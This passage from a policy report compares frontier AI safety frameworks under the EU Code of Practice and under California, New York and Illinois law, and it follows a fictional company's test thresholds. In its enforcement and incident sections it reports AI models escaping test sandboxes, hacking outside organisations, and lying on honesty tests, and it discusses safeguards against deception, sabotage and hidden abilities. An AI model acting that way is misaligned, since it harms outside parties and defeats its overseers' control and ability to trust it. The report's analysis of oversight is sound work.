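The public could also learn from outside researchers that a safeguard fails, even without seeing the full framework in which the company promised it. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules of conduct. It also may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases.

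### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's later list names 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and gives no reason for the lower number. Many of the 21 are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little effect on them for now.

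xAI signed only the safety chapter. It regarded the other two as harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reported, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from the Commission's list.

Nine of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments have signed the safety chapter. They include Mistral, which had published no framework by the end of 2025, and Cohere, whose framework METR found to contain no capability thresholds. Both have committed to set measurable tiers for all four risks if they place a model with systemic risk on the European market. Neither had set such tiers by the summit deadline. The other eleven Seoul signatories have not signed the chapter. Meta's absence matters most, since METR counted it among the six companies with the most complete frameworks.

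A company that does not sign the code of practice is still bound by the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must "demonstrate compliance through other means". It could use a safety framework of its own design, or conceivably comply without a single document of that kind. But it gives up legal certainty, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* noted. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

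### Does the Code go further than the Act?

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. Her defence addressed the Code's burden, but Meta's objection was about legal authority. The Code's text provides a better reply, since each commitment begins by citing the articles and recitals of the Act on which it rests. Samwald and colleagues also present the measures as ways of carrying out the Act's duties, and allow other methods that achieve equal or better safety.

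Meta nevertheless has a point about the detail. The Act requires a developer to evaluate its model and mitigate systemic risks, and it takes some interpretation to get from there to the Code's forecasts of future capabilities, "healthy risk culture" and search for outside evaluators. The usual reply is that signing the Code is voluntary, but how much that helps developers depends on what the AI Office accepts instead. Early signs suggest that the office judges all developers against the Code, whether or not they have signed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), Mätzler concluded that the office expects developers either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI developers, so this is an interested party's reading, though it is based on direct dealings with the regulator.

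This ambiguity has some use for an international minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations elsewhere. A government that thought ten commitments were too many could adopt only the first, which covers the framework.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed it to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order a company to change its practices (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a developer with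 a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

The fines are for breaches of the Act, which does not make it an offence for a company to break its own framework. If Larkfield broke its framework by releasing its model in March, the Commission would presumably have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. Breaking the framework would be good evidence of that failure.

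Staffing limits how much the AI Office can check. A handful of developers may each send it several long reports a year, all containing test data that specialists must interpret. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

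A later amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay anything described above. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

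The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies worldwide received them, and most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reported.

Two incidents had made the subject urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, Gao reported. But Commission officials said both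 companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to Euronext. If the officials are right, reporting to the regulator worked, but the public, including a leading member of parliament, could not see that it had.

Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the office's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The other topics she has named are external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. All three topics correspond to measures in the Code.

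By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules or opened a formal investigation of a developer's safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

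The cases may depend on whether the Act applies to internal testing. It exempts research activities, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both incidents. Stanciuc's report describes the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code clearly extends to development before release, and it lists isolated test environments among the security measures that signatories promise. But signing a voluntary code cannot widen the Commission's power to fine. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have broken a commitment to contain their models without violating the Act.

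## California: a published framework that the company must follow

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own published framework, whether or not anyone can show that the breach was dangerous. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the first state bill designed to address potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. It was also the first law to require developers to write a framework, publish it and follow it, which are the three parts of the proposed international minimum.

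### From a vetoed bill to a disclosure law

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 had drawn such opposition that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in a state matter, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 is narrower. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems.

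Newsom also commissioned a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around public disclosure, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the experts' recommendations for the new provisions.

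Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states and a way to shape AI policy "beyond our borders". But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying on another occasion that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Whom the law covers and what they must describe

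Only large frontier developers, those above both the 10^26 compute and $500 million revenue thresholds, have to write a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered at five to eight. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold only has to publish a basic model report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

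The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law limits to three kinds of event: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; it commits a serious crime, such as a cyberattack, without human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. This definition leaves out manipulation, one of the four risks listed in the EU Code.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the act, lists ten matters. Larkfield, the fictional company with the twofold test for biological weapons, has covered only some of them:

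| Matter the framework must describe | Does Larkfield's entry cover it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice | No |
| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company assesses them | Yes, the twofold result |
| 3. Mitigations based on those assessments | Yes, the filter and the secured weights |
| 4. Review of assessments and mitigations before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Partly: it covers release but not internal use |
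| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Partly: outsiders attack the filter, but none assess the risk |
| 6. When the company updates the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | No |
| 7. Security for the weights of unreleased models | Yes, in one sentence |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | No |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Yes, the head of safety and the board |
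| 10. Risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight | No |

Larkfield would therefore have many matters to address, but it could address most of them briefly. The law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each matter and sets no thresholds. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could probably meet the requirement on the fifth matter by writing that it does not use third parties.

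In ARI's extreme example of this reading, a company could say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and still comply. A disclosure law relies on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of publishing such a statement.

Under section 22757.12, a court could ask whether Larkfield followed its twofold rule, but the section contains no standard for deciding whether twofold was careful enough. The section therefore does not create the "duty of care" that Brookings finds in the statute and says courts and regulators can evaluate. As ARI points out, the law itself also does not order a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. A company has that duty only if it promised to do so in its framework.

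### What the company must do with the document

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make the company's description of itself legally binding. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU's AI Act does this.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify what counts as a good justification, so a company could presumably justify weakening its framework by saying that its competitors do less.

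The 30 days may also leave a gap. Suppose Larkfield had raised its trigger to tenfold on the day the testers got past its filter. The model's result, 31 tasks against 12, would no longer have met the trigger, and Larkfield could have started selling in March and published the new rule in April. Larkfield would argue that it followed the framework in force at the time. The state could answer that a company must comply with the framework it has published. That seems the better reading, but the section does not settle the point.

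Larkfield would have had more trouble with the model report, which is due by the day of release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Larkfield would have had to include a summary of the volunteers' results, which readers could have compared with the old twofold rule.

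Two bans on false statements support these duties. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework. No frontier developer of any size may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about its "management of catastrophic risk". Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

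A company may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The public can see that information was removed, and the state could ask for the full text in an investigation.

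Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports from whistleblowers, whom the act protects.

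Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly what Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, it is less than half an hour of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but the EU's maximum fine is far higher. A public finding that a company broke its safety commitments would probably be a more serious penalty than the fine.

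### The first year

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also had frameworks. Their revenues are far above the law's threshold, so whether it covers them depends on the models they have trained.

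Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon, and AI sabotage and loss of control. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Both companies also kept their older policies, a choice that became important after a dispute in February.

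The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

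OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

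Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. OpenAI instead clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, that OpenAI says in the report's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on a later page that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

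The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the wording, since a company invites suspicion when it first cites an unwritten condition at the moment it needs one. But nobody with authority has decided the matter. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had taken no publicly known action over the release.

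A second case from the same month was even less clear. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had also run additional evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, from which Gallagher inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model. If that is right, the law's sixth matter is a weak point, because it lets each company decide when a modified model needs a new report.

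The most serious event of the year was the escape of OpenAI's models and their hack of Hugging Face. State officials concluded that it did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported in September. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

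The duty to follow the framework does not depend on that threshold. OpenAI's new document states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. It is arguable whether an escape contradicts this statement, because the model was still run in a sandbox and "by default" allows exceptions.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

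Suppose a rival of Larkfield promises only "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models in its framework. Both companies release models in March with filters that testers can get past. Larkfield has broken the law because it promised 200 hours of failed attacks, but the rival can argue that its filter was appropriate. The main objection to California's design is that punishing broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones.

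The disputes so far support the first step of the argument, that exact promises are riskier for a company than vague ones. The clearest example came from xAI, before the law took effect. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model one week later that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company could only reply that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. OpenAI's promise was less exact, which gave it more room to argue. Google's promise depended on the words "meaningful" and "material", so an outsider could hardly prove a breach.

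OpenAI's documents offer a test of the second step, that companies respond by writing more loosely. The Preparedness Framework tied a High rating in cybersecurity to a particular group of safeguards, which gave the Midas Project a basis for its complaint. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three and a half months later, is now the company's official framework under SB 53. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, with fairly specific descriptions. At the third, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

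The document is much less specific about what happens once a model reaches a tier. OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". No tier requires a specific safeguard, and OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has reached one. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input. The tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and there are none for manipulation. If this document had applied in February, the Midas Project would have had no named safeguard to cite.

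The firm commitments in the new framework are mostly procedural. OpenAI will assess the framework every 12 months, record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, present material changes to a board committee, and publish them with reasons within 30 days. The document also names the subsidiary responsible for complying in each region and lists protections for model weights, such as encryption and approval by several people. An investigator could check all of these and learn whether OpenAI followed its process, but would learn little about whether the process kept a dangerous model off the market.

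Gallagher found Anthropic's compliance framework significantly thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Anthropic describes the framework more favourably, as an account of how it evaluates capabilities, approaches mitigations and protects model weights. Gallagher writes for the organisation that accused OpenAI, so this is a campaigner's reading. But it matches OpenAI's text, in which the company reserves its more demanding promises for the document it regards as voluntary.

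None of this proves that the law caused the looser wording. OpenAI had already loosened its release rule in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, and xAI's first draft and Cohere's framework were vague when no law required a framework. Companies also have ordinary reasons to write a separate legal document. OpenAI's must double as the public summary of its European framework, and the company explains that its Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently and uses no compute thresholds. The law gave companies a reason to keep their most exact promises out of the legally binding document, but it probably did not make them vaguer about safety in general.

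Exact promises can also cause trouble even without a law. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could mean a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in. But a legal penalty for breaking the promise would add to the pressure, which would affect judgements like OpenAI's finding that its model lacked long-range autonomy.

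In defense of the law, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that a law without detailed prescriptions suits a technology that changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", since prescriptive rules cannot keep up. Both arguments count against writing numbers into law, but a law could require companies to set exact numbers themselves. The EU's Code does this by requiring measurable tiers and an outline of the safeguards for each.

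Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, and suggests following the example of American accounting rules, which an expert non-profit writes under the supervision of a federal regulator. No such body exists for AI. Gallagher also makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that audits would not fix vague frameworks, because a company whose framework is easy to satisfy would pass.

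The statute partly answers this, though the public argument has mostly overlooked it. The ban on misleading statements about the "management of catastrophic risk" is not limited to the official framework, so the state could act if Anthropic misrepresented how it was applying its separate voluntary policy. The ban would not stop the company from openly dropping a voluntary promise, or from breaking one and admitting it.

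### Who would notice a breach

Even an exact promise does little if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. ARI objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and will probably reach only egregious cases. The February dispute partly supports this objection. The Midas Project was able to find the problem because it had two published documents to compare. But it could not test the model for long-range autonomy, and the dispute depended on whether the model had that capability.

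Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This criticism is fair about verification, since the company writes both the framework and the model reports. It is a little too harsh on the model reports, in which companies must summarise the results of their assessments as well as their intentions.

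In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 published in November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the law. They argue that rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while delay leaves the public exposed. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own practices and making them disclose evidence on which later laws can build. Even a vague framework is then useful, because it shows legislators where to demand more. This is an insider's defence, since one of the writers, Cuéllar, co-led the experts behind the law and has since joined Anthropic.

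Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", which appears to contradict ARI. The two views are compatible if the quotation is read as describing the general approach rather than the California statute. Section 22757.12 gives the state summaries and incident reports but no power to inspect a company or test a model, and the Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The report also treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. The state could make frameworks less vague if it can insist on detail when it implements the law, but only the legislature can fix the problem if ARI is right that even a framework promising almost nothing would comply.

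On 7 December 2026, near the end of SB 53's first year, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to revise the law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would place evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. Its co-sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is responsible for enforcing SB 53.

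## New York and Illinois: registration, rulemaking and outside audits

California's law does not require an outside check on whether a company follows its framework, and it is unclear how far the state can insist on more detail. New York has set up an office that can write rules, and Illinois will require a yearly external audit. Both states otherwise follow California closely, using the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and listing the same ten matters for a framework to describe.

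New York started with a much stricter bill.

### The ban that New York dropped

The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

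Under this ban, the legality of a release would not have depended only on the company's own promises. If the fictional Larkfield had released its model in March with the filter that testers had already beaten, the state could have argued that the risk was unreasonable, even if Larkfield's framework never mentioned biological weapons. "Deploy" also covered most internal use, so Larkfield could not have avoided the ban by keeping the model in-house.

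The bill also set a standard for the document, which it called a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. ARI's imaginary company, which announces that it does essentially nothing about these risks, would comply in California on ARI's reading, but it would not have had a valid protocol under the New York bill.

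Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The Assembly version of the New York State Legislature's amended *RAISE Act* replaces the entire original article.

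| | Bill of June 2025 | Amendment of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
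| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of the results |
| What the state can see | The protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No automatic access, but the new office may make developers send in their frameworks |
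| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The original bill also let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against a developer. The amended act mentions only fines.

Hochul explained in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That is a fair description of the ban. Courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, but they can draw on long experience with products such as cars and ladders, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier models.

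The memorandum's objection explains the other cuts much less well, since the rules on test records and on the state's access to the protocol were among the most specific in the bill. Two other explanations fit better. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. She also wanted to match California, and Government Technology quoted her statement that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

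The switch from spending to revenue reduces the obligations of a start-up that spends $1 billion on training but sells almost nothing. The 2025 bill would have applied to it in full, while the amended act only requires it to publish a basic model report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact.

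Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, likewise sees "a lot of similarities" between the old protocol and the new framework, and thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. The amendment explicitly requires a company to comply with its framework, requires the framework to cover models that circumvent oversight inside the company, and lowers the threshold for harms the law counts from 100 or more deaths or injuries to more than 50. But the framework, unlike the protocol, does not have to be good enough to reduce the risk appropriately.

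### Does "in detail" change what companies must publish?

A framework in California describes how a company "approaches" the ten matters, while one in New York "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them.

The word "handles" probably changes little, since a company that uses no outside evaluators could write that it handles the matter by relying on its own staff. "In detail" could matter more, because the Attorney General can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document". Larkfield's rival, whose framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", might therefore break New York's law the day it takes effect, without releasing any model. In California, the rival could answer that this short phrase describes its approach. OpenAI's similarly worded Frontier Governance Framework would be an obvious test case.

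This would partly offset the incentive to be vague that critics say California's design creates. A company would still have reason to avoid exact promises, but it could also be fined for making too few.

However, a detailed framework need not be strict. Larkfield could replace its twofold trigger with a tenfold one and still comply, as long as it explained the new rule in detail. New York also allows redactions on the same grounds as California, so some of the detail may never reach the public.

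The act does not define "in detail", and lawyers have paid the phrase little attention. DLA Piper (2026) finds the scope and substance of the three state laws "very similar" apart from the Illinois audit. The phrase will have no effect if New York's officials agree, but if they enforce it, the effect will probably reach beyond New York, because a developer has little reason to write a second, vaguer framework for California. Illinois legislators could have used New York's wording, which Hochul had signed two months earlier, but they chose California's "approaches" instead.

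### Registration and an office that can write rules

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts, and contains nothing about safety. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company names only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes or it transfers ownership of the model.

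The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a full year that is $365,000, or about six and a half hours of revenue for a company at the threshold. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the costs. The act does not give the office the power to shut down an unregistered model.

Registration may be most useful for showing which developers these laws cover. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed. So far, outsiders have had to guess whether companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have trained a model large enough to fall under California's law. New York's definitions are the same, so its list will show which companies think they are covered.

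The office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and is funded by the large developers. It can adopt rules to carry out the act. It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the act gives sending frameworks to the office as an example. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. The office could probably define "in detail" or require every framework to follow a template, but it probably could not set a risk threshold, since the additional requirements that the act mentions all concern information. The office can fine companies only over registration and fees. The Attorney General enforces the rest, including the duty to follow the framework.

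The office has somewhat more control over what it receives than California's disaster agency does. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, as in California, but they need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

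The faster deadline applies to very few events, because New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. Californian officials concluded that the escape of OpenAI's models and their hack of Hugging Face did not meet that definition, so a developer would probably not have to report a similar event in New York in 2027 either. The June 2025 bill would probably have covered such an event, because its definition included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting without a user's request, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

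Incident reports are confidential, but the office may pass them to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without their own law could then receive some of the information New York receives.

The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is small and new. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced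 a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The office does not appear to have published any draft rules by early December 2026. When the act takes effect in January, companies will therefore probably have to decide for themselves how much detail is enough. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the act.

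### Illinois and its start dates

The Illinois Senate passed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argued for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July.

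No member of the Illinois House voted against the bill. The votes are surprising because earlier proposals for outside audits failed in California, and an annual audit goes further than the modest bills that CSIS had seen become law.

Most of the duties begin on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the Senate's text, which the House did not amend, delays only the framework and the audit, by a year:

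| Start date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, registration and fees, whistleblower protections |
| 1 January 2028 | The published framework and the yearly audit. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. |

During 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's model report to summarise assessments made under its framework, although the state does not yet require developers to have one. In practice, companies can use the framework they wrote for California.

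The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but its 30 days to publish the results begin only when it receives the report, so the first reports could easily appear in 2029.

### What the auditor checks

The act requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and model reports, so the auditor checks whether the company has followed those rules, including its own framework. DLA Piper describes the law as requiring audits of AI models, which could be misread to mean that the auditor tests the models for dangerous capabilities.

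In Larkfield's case, the auditor would ask whether the company had released a model that its twofold rule should have held back. The auditor could also find out whether Larkfield had counted its volunteers' tasks honestly. A company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The records behind the figures of 31 and 12 would surely qualify. But the auditor would not have to decide whether it is safe to set the trigger at a twofold result.

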